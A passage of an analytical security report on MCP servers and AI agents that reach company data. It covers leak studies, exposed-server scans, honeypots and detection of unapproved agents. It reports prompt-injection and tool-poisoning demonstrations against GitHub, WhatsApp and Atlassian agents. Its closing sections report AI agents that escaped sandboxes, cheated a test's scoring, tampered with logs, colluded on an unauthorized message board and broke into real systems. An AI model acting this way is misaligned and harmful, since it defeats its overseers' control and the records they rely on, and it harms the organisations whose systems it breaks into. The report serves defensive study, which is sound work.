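Two of the flaws they document were in Anthropic's own server for Git, a system that tracks versions of project files. One tool accepted files from outside the project, and a second then displayed their contents. The maintainers have fixed this and removed a third tool that could turn any writable folder into a project. A log of tool names alone would have shown two routine Git operations, but the file path in the arguments would have revealed the problem if the host or the server had logged it.

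### Passwords and tokens in server logs

Servers can also expose sensitive values, such as passwords, tokens and email addresses, through logs, outgoing web requests or tool replies. In *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a program to trace whether such values could reach any of these outputs in the code of 10,655 servers, written in five programming languages. The program flagged 1,317 servers, or 12.4%.

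The researchers checked 200 flagged servers by hand and confirmed 192, which gives a precision of 96%. They call the remaining 4% a false-positive rate, but they could not have measured one from a sample of only flagged servers. For the same reason, their statement that they observed no missed leaks is weak evidence of high recall.

Most of the reported "leakage" is logging. The program found 1,110 servers that print or log secrets such as passwords and tokens, and 628 that print or log personal details, with some servers doing both. Only 43 had a path from a sensitive value to a web request or a tool's reply, and ten had such a path from a sensitive file. Together, these two groups make up at most about 0.5% of the servers.

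Some of the flagged flows may also be harmless. One of the three published case studies describes a server that reads an API key from its settings and puts it in the header of an outgoing request. This appears to be the normal way to log in to the search service that issued the key.

The logging problem still matters, particularly for companies that follow the NSA's advice to send their records to a central security system. If a server writes bearer tokens to its log, the company will copy the tokens to that system too, and anyone who can read the log there can use them. A company should check a server's logs for secrets before collecting them.

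Hardcoded secrets were in 293 of the 10,655 servers (2.7%), far below the 18.1% that Ma and colleagues found. Database servers need a password to work, which may explain much of the gap, but the studies also used different rules. *MAP*'s five authors all worked on both studies, so the two results are not independent.

### How harmless tools expose data together

`list_contracts` can't send anything, and Marta's email tool can't read the database, so a reviewer who looked at each separately could reasonably approve both. But an agent with access to both tools could email the company's contracts to a stranger.

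Ordinary code scanners have trouble finding this risk because they look for a path in the code along which one function passes data to another, and no such path exists between the two tools. The model connects them when it copies the result of one call into the arguments of the next. *MCP-38* points out that an attacker who manipulates the agent gains the combined capabilities of all its tools.

In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) built a scanner called SCAN-MCP to look for such combinations. It first finds the code behind each tool, and a language model identifies where data enters that code and what it can affect. For each ordered pair of tools on a server, the model then judges whether the first could supply something that the second uses, such as a file or a database record. Fixed rules keep only chains of up to four tools that begin with untrusted input and end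 in an operation that could affect the machine or send data over a network. A model then writes a test with a predicted effect for each remaining candidate, including flaws in single tools.

SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports from 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools. Of these reports, 8,422 (31%) were chains. To see how many reports were real, analysts tried to reproduce, on isolated machines, all 150 reports from 100 of the servers. They confirmed 124 (83%), including 19 of the 20 chains.

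They then repeated the 19 confirmed chains from the same starting state, using only the last tool in each. None produced the predicted effect. This is the study's most convincing result because it shows that the earlier steps were necessary, at least under the conditions tested.

One confirmed chain involved a widely used server that lets agents operate a web browser. A browser needs its tools for opening a page, clicking and uploading a file, but together they could send a private file from the user's machine to an outsider's web page. The maintainers first said the problem was outside the project's security scope, and about two weeks later they changed how the upload tool handles file paths.

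The 83% figure can't be reliably applied to all 27,123 reports, because the 19 confirmed chains came from only nine servers and the sample included no reports from servers with at least 50 tools, which produced 31% of all chain reports. SCAN-MCP also misses flaws. On the same 100 servers, Tencent's scanner AI-Infra-Guard found 43 confirmed flaws in single tools that SCAN-MCP had not reported, although only 37% of AI-Infra-Guard's reports were correct. The researchers collected the servers between April and July 2025, so newer servers are missing and maintainers may have since fixed some of the flaws.

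SCAN-MCP examines combinations within one server, but Marta's contracts and email tools are on two. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examines combinations across servers. In the attack it describes, one tool brings in outside text containing a prompt injection, another reads private data, and a third sends that data out. The study found that 1,062 of 12,230 tools (8.7%) could take part in such an attack, spread over 370 of 1,360 servers (27.2%). A company's exposure depends on which of these tools it has connected to the same agent, and public code doesn't contain that information.

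Data can also end up in the wrong place without an attacker. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave five models access to eight trustworthy servers and assigned them routine tasks, such as migrating a project or writing a report. They planted fake credentials in the files and databases and checked whether the agents copied them elsewhere. The full experiment had 147 tasks and 3,615 runs.

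Some tasks told the agent to copy everything, so it could hardly leave out the credentials. Li and colleagues therefore based their main measure on tasks that asked only for an output such as a summary, report or script. Even in those tasks, between 11.5% and 41.3% of runs violated the policy, depending on the model. The rate varied even more by the kind of data transfer. For GPT-5.4, it ranged from zero to 74.4%, with violations concentrated in transfers from web browsers.

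With the most effective instructions, the rate was 0.3%, but general reminders to be careful had little effect. The study dates from April 2026, and newer models have since replaced those it tested, so its percentages may no longer hold. The tasks still show why monitoring is difficult. Each read and each write was permitted, so a monitor could detect the violation only by comparing what the agent had read with what it later wrote. Li and colleagues could do this by searching for exact strings because they had planted the credentials themselves. A company would have to recognize its own sensitive data, possibly after the agent has reworded it, and link calls that no longer share a session.

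### The growing use of tools that act

The consequences of excess privilege also depend on whether agents mainly read data or change it. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) analyzed 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers, covering November 2024 to February 2026. A language model sorted them into tools that read data, tools that help an agent reason, and "action" tools, which change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Human reviewers agreed with this classification 81% of the time.

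Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. Among servers published by registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. (The starting point is 24% in a figure caption in the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same research.) The number of public servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

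General tools for controlling a browser or a whole computer drove much of the growth in downloads. They are hard to monitor by name because a call to `browser_click` could be opening a weather forecast or exporting the customer list, while a call to `list_contracts` at least indicates what kind of data the agent is requesting. With action tools, an alert may also arrive after the agent has changed or deleted something.

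The size of the shift is uncertain because Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and downloads measure installations, not tool calls. The method counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server, even if the user wanted just one. Action tools made up 36% of published tools, and reading tools made up 51%. Servers mainly for software development and IT accounted for 90% of downloads, so the trend largely reflects programmers' tools.

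The figures also exclude remote servers and the ready-made connectors in commercial chatbots, which an employee like Marta would usually use to reach customer records. Stein cautions that the downloads may mostly reflect developers' experiments rather than routine use in companies.

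## Scans for exposed and unapproved servers

A company can't learn from published code which servers its employees run. Its logs don't help much either, because a gateway records only the traffic that reaches it, and nobody collects logs from a server they don't know about. Suppose Marta's colleague Jonas gets tired of waiting for the IT department. He installs a free AI assistant and a database server from a public registry, and puts his database password in the server's settings. The assistant can now read contracts without calling `list_contracts`, and the database log shows the reads under Jonas's name, as if he had typed the queries himself.

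An *unapproved server* is one in use at a company without its security staff's knowledge or consent. The staff have to find the server before they can monitor it, and how they find it depends on where it runs.

### On a laptop or open to the internet

Jonas's server runs on his laptop. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) explains that remote networks can't reach a local server like this, so no internet scan will find it.

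A developer at the same company might instead put a copy of the contracts server on a cloud platform to try it from home. Padilla names several popular platforms that give each program a public web address and don't require a login. Unless the developer adds a login, anyone who finds the address can list and call the server's tools.

In *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, Muncaster (2026) cites a June 2025 analysis of 7,000 servers by Backslash Security. Hundreds of them accepted connections from anyone on the same local network. For a server on a laptop, that could be the network at an office or a café. Internet scans miss these servers too.

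### Internet scans from July 2025 to July 2026

The security company Knostic found 1,862 servers on the public internet, in a scan that MCP Playground's *From Shodan to Shell* dates to July 2025. Its researchers checked 119 by hand, and all 119 returned their tool lists without a login. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* concludes that none of the servers were secure, but the search selected servers that answered a request without credentials, so it was unlikely to find many secure ones. The 1,862 is a count of servers that were open at the time of the scan, and it can't be used to work out what share of all servers were open.

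Bitsight also scanned the internet and found roughly 1,000 servers that lacked authorization. The news site SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the result on 11 December and mentioned servers connected to customer relationship systems. The count is lower than Knostic's, but Bitsight tested only addresses it had already judged likely to host MCP. Cruz adds in *It's 2 AM* that some of the servers were open for good reason, for example to let AI applications read a product's public documentation.

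Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports much higher numbers, with 12,520 services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Censys began collecting the data only on 24 April, so much of that growth was probably its scanner finding services that were already online. It also counted services rather than addresses, and a single address hosted 177 of them. About 43% of the services in the April count had exactly the same set of tool names as at least one other, so the number of separate organizations must be considerably smaller. Based on tool names, Censys classified 1,056 services as direct database queries and 43 as customer relationship management.

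*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) is more useful for judging how common open servers are, because it also counted servers that required a login. Of 7,973 live servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered tools without authentication. Another 29% used fixed tokens or keys, and the rest used OAuth. The researchers tested 119 of the OAuth servers in depth and found at least one login flaw in each. But they had to exclude 316 others because of strict enterprise access controls, so that result largely omits the servers that companies guard most carefully.

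The newest of these scans is Padilla's, from July 2026. In four runs, Padilla confirmed 640 different servers and actively tested 414, of which 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth login. That share is probably too high, because Padilla left servers that refused the opening request out of the active tests. A server without OAuth may also still require a key. In the run of 21 July, 106 of 464 servers (23%) offered tools without requiring any credential.

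| Scan | What counted as a server | What the researchers read or ran | Sensitive data confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg, July 2025 | A live system that answered in MCP without credentials | Tool lists of the 119 checked by hand; no tools run | None |
| Cruz, December 2025 | A live system that accepted an MCP connection without authorization | Tool lists of all; inferred what the tools could do | None |
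| Censys, April 2026 | A live service that answered in MCP, with several possible per machine | Lists of tools, resources and prompts; nothing run | None |
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | A live system that answered in MCP, with or without a login | Login behavior and advertised features; closer checks of some open servers | Customer records on one server |
| Padilla, July 2026 | A live system that completed an MCP connection | Tool lists; tools run on many of the 414 tested | None reported, but 68 flaws |

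Each team looked in different places and accepted different evidence, so these counts can't be used to measure growth. Padilla's count of 640 came three months after Censys's 12,520, but nobody attributes the 95% drop to a decline in the protocol's use.

Padilla also found that 193 (41.6%) of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July were unreachable three days later, and concluded that developers deploy servers quickly and without security review. That may well be right, but the scan collected no data on security reviews. A server could also have been suspended on a free hosting plan or too slow to answer. Whatever the cause, a list of servers can go out of date within a week.

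### Why an open server isn't proof of a breach

An open server can lead to a breach only if its tools work, they reach real data, and someone without permission uses them. A list of the server's tools doesn't show whether any of these conditions hold. Censys notes that a server may advertise a tool for running commands that does nothing, or that requires a separate token when called. On 18 hosts, its researchers found a server with "prod-corp" in its name that seemed to offer production settings and API keys. They judged it most likely a decoy or a test, because none of the data looked real.

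Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's customer relationship system, meant for internal use but left without authentication. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records containing customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The researchers reported the exposure to the affected party. They don't give the sample size, so this case can't be used to estimate how common such exposures are.

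Even that case is a confirmed exposure, not a known theft. The company would need the server's log of tool calls to find out whether anyone else had read the records. Without a log, it could neither confirm nor rule out a breach.

### What OX Security examined

In September 2026, OX Security published an analysis titled *15,465 MCP Servers, 0 Governance*. According to Muncaster, the researchers took the servers from three public registries and analyzed 5,095 unique hostnames. Muncaster doesn't mention any testing of running servers or review of their code, so the 15,465 is best read as a count of published listings rather than running servers.

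Nearly 16% of the hostnames resolved to IP addresses outside the United States, including in Russia and China. This matters to a company with rules on where its data may go. MCP has no field for a server's region, so an agent can't check those rules from the protocol alone, and the location of an IP address doesn't show where the operator stores the data. A server outside the United States isn't a flaw in itself, and a German company might prefer one in Germany.

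More than 2% of the hostnames (over 100) no longer pointed to a server, and some were available to buy. This smaller figure seems more worrying because a buyer could impersonate the original server, and an agent with the old hostname in its settings would connect to the impostor. A company can check its own settings for such names without contacting anyone's server.

OX Security also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with an old model, Haiku 3.5. A malicious server requested a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested a file of secrets and received it without a second prompt. Anthropic replied that this is the documented behavior of that permission. An inventory should therefore record what each server's approval covers, as well as whether the server is approved.

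### Decoys and their visitors

A *honeypot* is a decoy system with no business purpose, so any connection to it is worth checking. Decoys can show whether strangers are looking for MCP servers, which a count of open servers can't.

GreyNoise, a company that tracks internet scanning, set up three kinds of MCP decoy. One was open, one required a key, and the third imitated a developer's server with an exposed key. Visitors found every decoy within days. After that, the decoys received only the ordinary probes that reach anything on the internet, and no attacks specific to MCP. mbgsec's commentary *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (7 November 2025) calls it strange that not even security vendors' scans appeared. That is a fair point, since Knostic had already scanned for such servers in July. A short experiment might explain the absence, but GreyNoise's summary doesn't give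 its length.

OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarizes an experiment with an open decoy between May and July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached the decoy, 596 of them used the protocol, and 24 of those (4%) exploited it. The 24 ran 628 shell commands, read files 255 times and looked up stored secrets 248 times. Three stolen credentials were later used against a live Amazon cloud account, in two cases to run AI models there. Tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July, although OffSeq doesn't say whether 877 is a running total. OffSeq also doesn't name the researchers, so these numbers deserve less weight than those from a published study.

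Probes also reach companies that have no MCP servers. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) reviewed 14 days of logs from one small web host and found systematic searches for MCP servers and for AI assistants' configuration files, though the host had neither. Such requests in a company's logs therefore don't necessarily mean that somebody has singled it out.

*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a decoy that imitates 14 AI services, including an MCP server. It answers every request with prepared text and never runs anything a visitor submits, so it can't record what intruders would have done after their code ran. In its first deployment, three sources used its imitation of a feature for testing MCP connections to send it a program that steals cloud credentials. The program matched no single known vulnerability, but a general check for suspicious structure in requests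 caught it.

Their design notes contain a warning that also applies to ordinary servers. Under the standard network settings for software containers, every request appears to come from the same internal address. No error message appears, and the log looks complete. A company that runs its contracts server this way could log thousands of requests that all seem to come from one machine.

### Finding agents on company computers

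Scans and decoys won't find Jonas's server. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a security vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. The vendor found servers missing from the companies' central inventories. Developers are surely more likely than salespeople to have these servers installed, so the figure shouldn't be applied to a whole workforce.

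Canale and Soulis sort the agents on Windows computers into nine classes:

- coding agents run from a command line
- desktop agents
- code editors built around AI
- AI extensions for other editors
- programs that run models locally
- browsers with built-in agents
- frameworks for building agents
- home-made agents
- supporting infrastructure, including MCP servers

They also distinguish six kinds of trace. Software can leave an identity (such as its name and publisher's signature), an installation record, configuration files and a history of past use. While it runs, it also has network connections and a process structure (which programs started which others). A commercial coding agent on the test computer left all six. A home-made agent, written as a short Python script, left two: a connection to an AI service and a command shell it had started. MCP servers are most visible in the process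 structure and configuration files, where assistants record which servers to start.

The obvious approach is to look for agent-like behavior, such as a program that keeps an encrypted connection open and runs commands. Canale and Soulis argue that this can't be enough. Take an agent and replace the AI service it talks to with an ordinary one, such as a catalogue of software packages. The result is a harmless automation script with the same processes, connections and timing, which they call the agent's *behavioral twin*. For any detector `f` that looks only at behavior:

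```
behavior(agent) = behavior(twin)
so f(behavior(agent)) = f(behavior(twin))
```

The detector has to flag both or neither. Canale and Soulis accept that a richer description of behavior, including, for instance, the timing of a model's answer as it arrives, might separate real agents from real scripts. But the same problem occurs beyond laptops. The departing colleague's export of every contract looks the same as the one made for the year-end accounts.

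Their program, Agent Detector, therefore combines behavior with identity. It checks which programs are connected to a known AI service and whether those programs also run commands, and it adds evidence from the other traces. It looks for matches to a catalog of 39 tools and 184 entries for AI services. It doesn't read prompts or file contents or block anything, but the user has to acknowledge a notice about company policy.

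The test compared Agent Detector with three simpler detectors on 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads, including three twins and five ordinary programming tasks. Each agent and workload ran five times on a single laptop. In the table, a program counts as flagged if the detector flagged it in most runs, with a standard user's permissions.

| Detector | Agents flagged, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 | Precision |
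|---|---|---|---|
| List of known program names | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Behavior of script-running programs | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| Behavior of any program | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 100% |

Both behavioral rules flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. Agent Detector also found an MCP server running by itself, which it recognized from the command that started it.

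The perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Agent Detector caught two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs, and with administrator permissions it missed one altogether. The program was changed after earlier versions failed on some of the same cases, so those cases no longer test it fairly, as the paper acknowledges. The test also included only nine harmless workloads. Even if they were a random sample, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 34%.

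Three more agents went undetected in a separate set of tests. One reached its model through a service missing from the catalog, one ran for only five seconds, and one ran inside a virtual machine.

Timing is the larger problem in practice. In the main test, the scans came seconds after each agent started, but a company would scan once an hour. Scans at 40 random moments caught a working agent with intermittent connections 15 times (38%). If each hourly scan independently had that chance, eight scans over a working day would have about a 98% chance of catching the agent at least once. An agent that Jonas used for a single hour would more likely be missed than caught. The odds of detection are worse for AI services that share network addresses with other websites, because the detector then depends on a Windows record that expired within five minutes in the tests.

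Hourly findings also form a timeline of when each employee works with an agent. Canale and Soulis advise companies to decide before deployment how long to keep these records and who may search them.

### Repeated scans and an inventory

The NSA recommends that companies regularly scan their networks for MCP servers that lack authentication, have known flaws or run outdated versions, were installed outside the approved process, or have unrestricted connections to or from the internet. Servers may change the network port they use, so the agency advises comparing each scan report with the previous one. Padilla's figures on disappearing servers support regular scanning, since a yearly audit would miss most of the servers that came and went.

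The agency also wants an inventory of every deployed agent and tool, with versions, patch history and known security concerns. The inventory and the scan results are most useful when compared. A server that appears in a scan but not in the inventory is either unapproved or badly documented. A server that appears only in the inventory may have been shut down, or the scan may not be able to reach it.

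Jonas's server would be on neither list, because it doesn't listen on the network and he never told anyone about it. To find it, the company would have to look on the laptop, most reliably in the assistant's configuration file, which stays there when the assistant is closed. The tested version of Agent Detector reads such files in the user's profile but not in individual project folders. Even with a complete list of configured servers, the security team would still have to work out which ones can reach customer records.

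## Reported incidents and demonstrations

Companies can use public cases to judge how agents' access to customer records is likely to go wrong. Some cases are real incidents, and others are demonstrations that researchers staged on their own accounts. A demonstration shows that an attack worked on the software tested, but not that anyone has used it against a company.

The cases also differ in what started the access. In *attacker-led* access, a malicious person causes it, for example by planting text in a contract's notes field. In *fault-led* access, a mistake in software or settings exposes data to people who may never have looked for it. In *agent-led* access, the agent goes beyond its task without an attacker or an instruction to do so. For example, if the contracts server refuses a call, Marta's assistant might find Jonas's database password in a settings file and use it to get the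 answer.

### Demonstrations on GitHub, WhatsApp and Atlassian

On GitHub, anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a software project's public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test in which a user asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues in a public repository. One issue contained a prompt injection. The agent read the user's private repositories and copied details from them, including the user's salary and a plan to move to South America, into a proposed code change on the public one, where anyone could see them.

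Invariant Labs calls this a critical vulnerability in GitHub's MCP server, but also says that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching it. The second description is more accurate. The user had given the agent access to both repositories, and the agent used that access to follow a stranger's instructions. Claude Desktop, the host application, asks users to confirm each tool call by default, though many choose "always allow". The test didn't measure how many users would have noticed and refused the harmful call.

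The researchers ran the agent themselves, so they had a full record of its steps, which they published. They also proposed a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. The rule would block this leak, but it would also prevent a developer from using the agent to compare two projects. The protocol has since dropped sessions, so a gateway enforcing the rule would need a substitute for them. Invariant Labs adds that many ready-made detectors of prompt injection miss the attack, but it does not name them or give figures.

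In August 2025, GitHub began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). This blocks one common way that credentials leak, but it doesn't address the leak in the demonstration, which exposed a salary.

The second demonstration, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), used tool poisoning. The agent was connected to a trusted server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages and to another that the researchers controlled. The researchers' server first offered a harmless tool, which the user approved. When the server started a second time, it replaced the tool's description with one that contained a prompt injection. The agent then sent the user's chat history to a number the researchers had chosen.

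Some applications displayed a tool's description at installation but did not notify the user when it changed. Some published detection rules look for this kind of change. The agent never had to call the researchers' tool. The data left in an ordinary message through the trusted WhatsApp server, and WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent this because the agent could read the messages just as the user could. The user still had to confirm the message before it was sent, but the confirmation window looked harmless unless the user checked the recipient's number and the full text.

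The researchers later got a similar result without a malicious server. They sent the user a WhatsApp message containing a prompt injection, and this time the agent leaked contacts. They found this attack somewhat harder and suggest that models may give less weight to text in a tool's reply than to text in its description. This is only a hypothesis, because they report no success rate for either attack. Both demonstrations date from spring 2025, and newer models may respond differently.

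Willison (2025) summarizes a similar demonstration by the security company Cato on the MCP server of Atlassian, the maker of the ticket tracker Jira. An outsider filed a support ticket containing a prompt injection. When an employee used an agent to handle the ticket, the agent acted with the employee's permissions and could put internal data into the ticket, where the outsider could read it. This may be the most realistic of the demonstrations for a company, because a support desk has to accept text from strangers.

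### Asana's exposure of data across customers

Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that its customers' AI assistants could work with their project and task data. A bug in the server could give users at one company access to another company's records. In a notice quoted by UpGuard (2025), Asana told customers that no hacking or malicious activity was involved.

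The reachable data included projects, teams and tasks, within limits set by each user's permissions. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reported about 1,000 affected customers, meaning those whose data may have been reachable, and said the exposed data could have included discussions and uploaded files. UpGuard found no indication that anyone had viewed another company's records.

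Asana identified the bug itself on 4 June, 34 days after the release, and took the server offline. UpGuard doesn't explain how Asana found it. Customers received the notice on 16 June. Until then, Asana's public status page showed only that the server was undergoing "maintenance", as recorded in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025). The server came back on 17 June. SANS's *NewsBites* reports that Asana had reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect by hand.

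Asana offered customers logs and metadata for their own MCP users, along with a list of users whose data others might have read. It also asked customers to review what they had recently accessed through the server and delete anything that belonged to another company. An affected company therefore depended on Asana's logs and on other customers' honesty. Asana promised a full account of the incident, but only on request. Its public statements do not make clear whether the logs ruled out any viewing or were not detailed enough to settle the question.

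### The fake Postmark package

Postmark sends email on behalf of other companies' software. In September 2025, someone using its name published an MCP server called `postmark-mcp` on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. The first 15 versions let an AI assistant send email through Postmark, as advertised. Version 1.0.16 also sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not yet published an MCP server on npm.

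The security company Koi noticed the change when its software flagged version 1.0.16. Its researchers traced the copying of emails to one added line of code. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version. The copied emails could include anything a company sends through the package, such as password resets and invoices.

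The number of emails the attacker received is much less certain. Koi assumed that 20% of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use, which gave 300 organizations. At 10 to 50 emails each per day, the attacker would have received 3,000 to 15,000 emails daily. Koi calls this a guess, and it is probably too high. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the package's first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the package had two days to build a reputation, whereas Koi's account suggests months. It would have had few established users, and automated systems that copy or scan each new release probably made many of the downloads. Neither Koi nor Postmark names an affected company or counts the emails taken.

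The case also shows how much the choice of log matters. According to Koi, the email tool appears to the assistant to work normally, because it sends every message and reports success. Koi and Postmark both tell users to check their email logs, where a blind copy to the attacker's domain would identify an affected message. Koi also writes that MCP servers bypass email gateways and every other security control. That claim seems too strong, since Koi's own advice relies on records from the email system.

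After Koi contacted the developer, the package disappeared from npm, but copies already installed kept sending emails to the attacker.

### Microsoft logs with missing entries

The next two faults concern Microsoft products rather than MCP servers. They are relevant because a company that buys an agent usually has to rely on the vendor's logs to learn what the agent read.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can summarize a company's files. On 4 July 2025, a researcher at the security training company Pistachio was generating log entries to test a new product and found that some were missing. Copilot had summarized a file, but the audit log did not record that it had read the file. The omission depended on how the user worded the request. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, it could occur with any file and could also happen by accident.

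Accounts differ on what was missing. Pistachio describes the log as empty, while *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (TonyRedmond, 2025) refers to file data missing from Copilot's audit records. If the departing colleague had used Copilot to read the price list, a record without a file name would still show an investigator that he was using Copilot at that time, but an empty log would not.

Microsoft rated the fault "important" and fixed it on 17 August 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. Microsoft told Pistachio that it did not plan to inform customers. Pistachio later learned that Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had reported the same problem a year earlier. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) lists no specific harm from the fault. This is weak reassurance, because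 evidence of harm would normally come from the log that was missing entries. Pistachio says that every organization that used Copilot before the fix probably has an incorrect log. That is plausible for a company with heavy use, but nobody has published how often entries went missing.

Logs record a file that Copilot reads for Marta as a Copilot interaction, and a file that she opens herself as a file access. Pistachio considers this correct, and it helps separate the agent's activity from the person's. But even with complete logs, an analyst who searched only for file accesses would miss everything the agent read.

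The second fault affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, describes a simple test by the monitoring company Datadog. The researchers changed a test agent's settings, waited 24 hours for the log to catch up, and searched for the events that Microsoft's documentation promised. Four kinds of event were missing:

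- changes to the agent's login requirement
- changes to the recording of its conversations
- sharing the agent with other users
- publishing a new version

Someone with permission to edit an agent could therefore have exposed its data to outsiders without leaving a record of the change or the conversations that followed. Knowles reports no case of anyone doing this.

Datadog reported the gaps on 2 September 2025, and by mid-October all four events appeared in the log. On 13 November, two were missing again. Microsoft prepared another fix, but in March 2026 the two events still appeared only sometimes or not at all, and Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the problem. A company that checked its logs only in October would have concluded they were complete. Datadog's test needs no special tools, and a company could repeat it after each update by making a harmless change and confirming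 that a log entry appears.

### Access sought by agents themselves

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. The models then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, a safety research organization. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on events between 7 and 13 July, according to METR's introduction to the findings, which beSpacific (2026) reposted.

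*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes communicated through an unauthorized message board. Within four hours, they had a way to cheat on every task in ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. They then spent days trying to get the test's scoring program to accept the cheat, and some tried to tamper with logs. The investigators concluded that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

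MCP has no confirmed role in the incident. The incident is only indirectly relevant to a company with MCP servers, but the attempts to alter logs are a good reason to store records where the agents that produce them have no write access.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. These cases were both fault-led and agent-led, because the error made the systems reachable and the models then broke into them. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the anti-hacking safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products.

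A controlled test gives a better idea of how often a model will use credentials or files from outside its sandbox when it has the chance. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports the same improvement, but both articles relay Anthropic's own results, so they count as one piece of evidence.

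A company can't multiply 3.1% by the number of tasks its agents perform to predict how often they will exceed their authority. The weakened sandbox gave the model opportunities that a well-run system would not, though a badly run one might offer more. Mythos 5.2 also flagged its situation as a possible test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. The fall from 39% is still an improvement on this test, and it suggests that the choice of model can greatly change how often an agent picks up a password like the one Jonas left in his settings.

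### Access that nobody noticed

Public cases are a biased sample, because somebody has to notice an event before anyone can report it. In Anthropic's review, for example, the first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found the three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these in August 2026 while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed, which began by scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million (1.9%) that the scan flagged and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

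The wider search is good evidence that such incidents were rare in Anthropic's tests, but weaker evidence that there were only four. Even if the four known incidents were a random sample of all of them, a search that catches only about 40% of incidents could have found all four. Anthropic also designed the search after seeing these four, so the search was more likely to find incidents that resembled them.

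Few companies keep a full transcript of what their agents do, and the NSA found that many MCP implementers log little or nothing. The table compares how the real events in this section were discovered.

| Event | Time before anyone noticed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Asana's server | 34 days | Asana identified the bug; no public account of how |
| `postmark-mcp` | At most 9 days | A security company's software flagged the new version |
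| Missing file accesses in Copilot | Unknown; the first known report came about a year before the fix | A researcher was testing another product |
| Missing events in Copilot Studio | Unknown | Researchers were studying a different problem |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | About seven months | Staff were collecting transcripts for METR |

In three of the five cases, people found the problem while working on something else. No published account attributes the discovery to a customer's routine monitoring. Such monitoring may still catch problems, since a company that catches an employee misusing an agent has little reason to announce it.

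Publication adds a second filter. The relationship is simple:

```
reported events = actual events × share noticed × share of those published
```

The number of known incidents can't be turned into a rate, because nobody has measured what share of events companies notice or what share of those they publish. As a hypothetical example, if companies noticed one event in five and published one in ten of those, there would be two public reports for every 100 events. A rise in reports could also mean that companies have started to keep better logs.

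The public cases probably also overrepresent some problems. Anyone can download and inspect an npm package, but only the company that runs a private contracts server can examine it. Invariant Labs, Koi and Datadog all sell security or monitoring products, which gives them a reason to look for striking failures and publish them. Nobody has the same incentive to find quieter cases of unintended access, such as an agent reading bank details it didn't need. The vendors' findings can still be correct, and Postmark confirmed Koi's.

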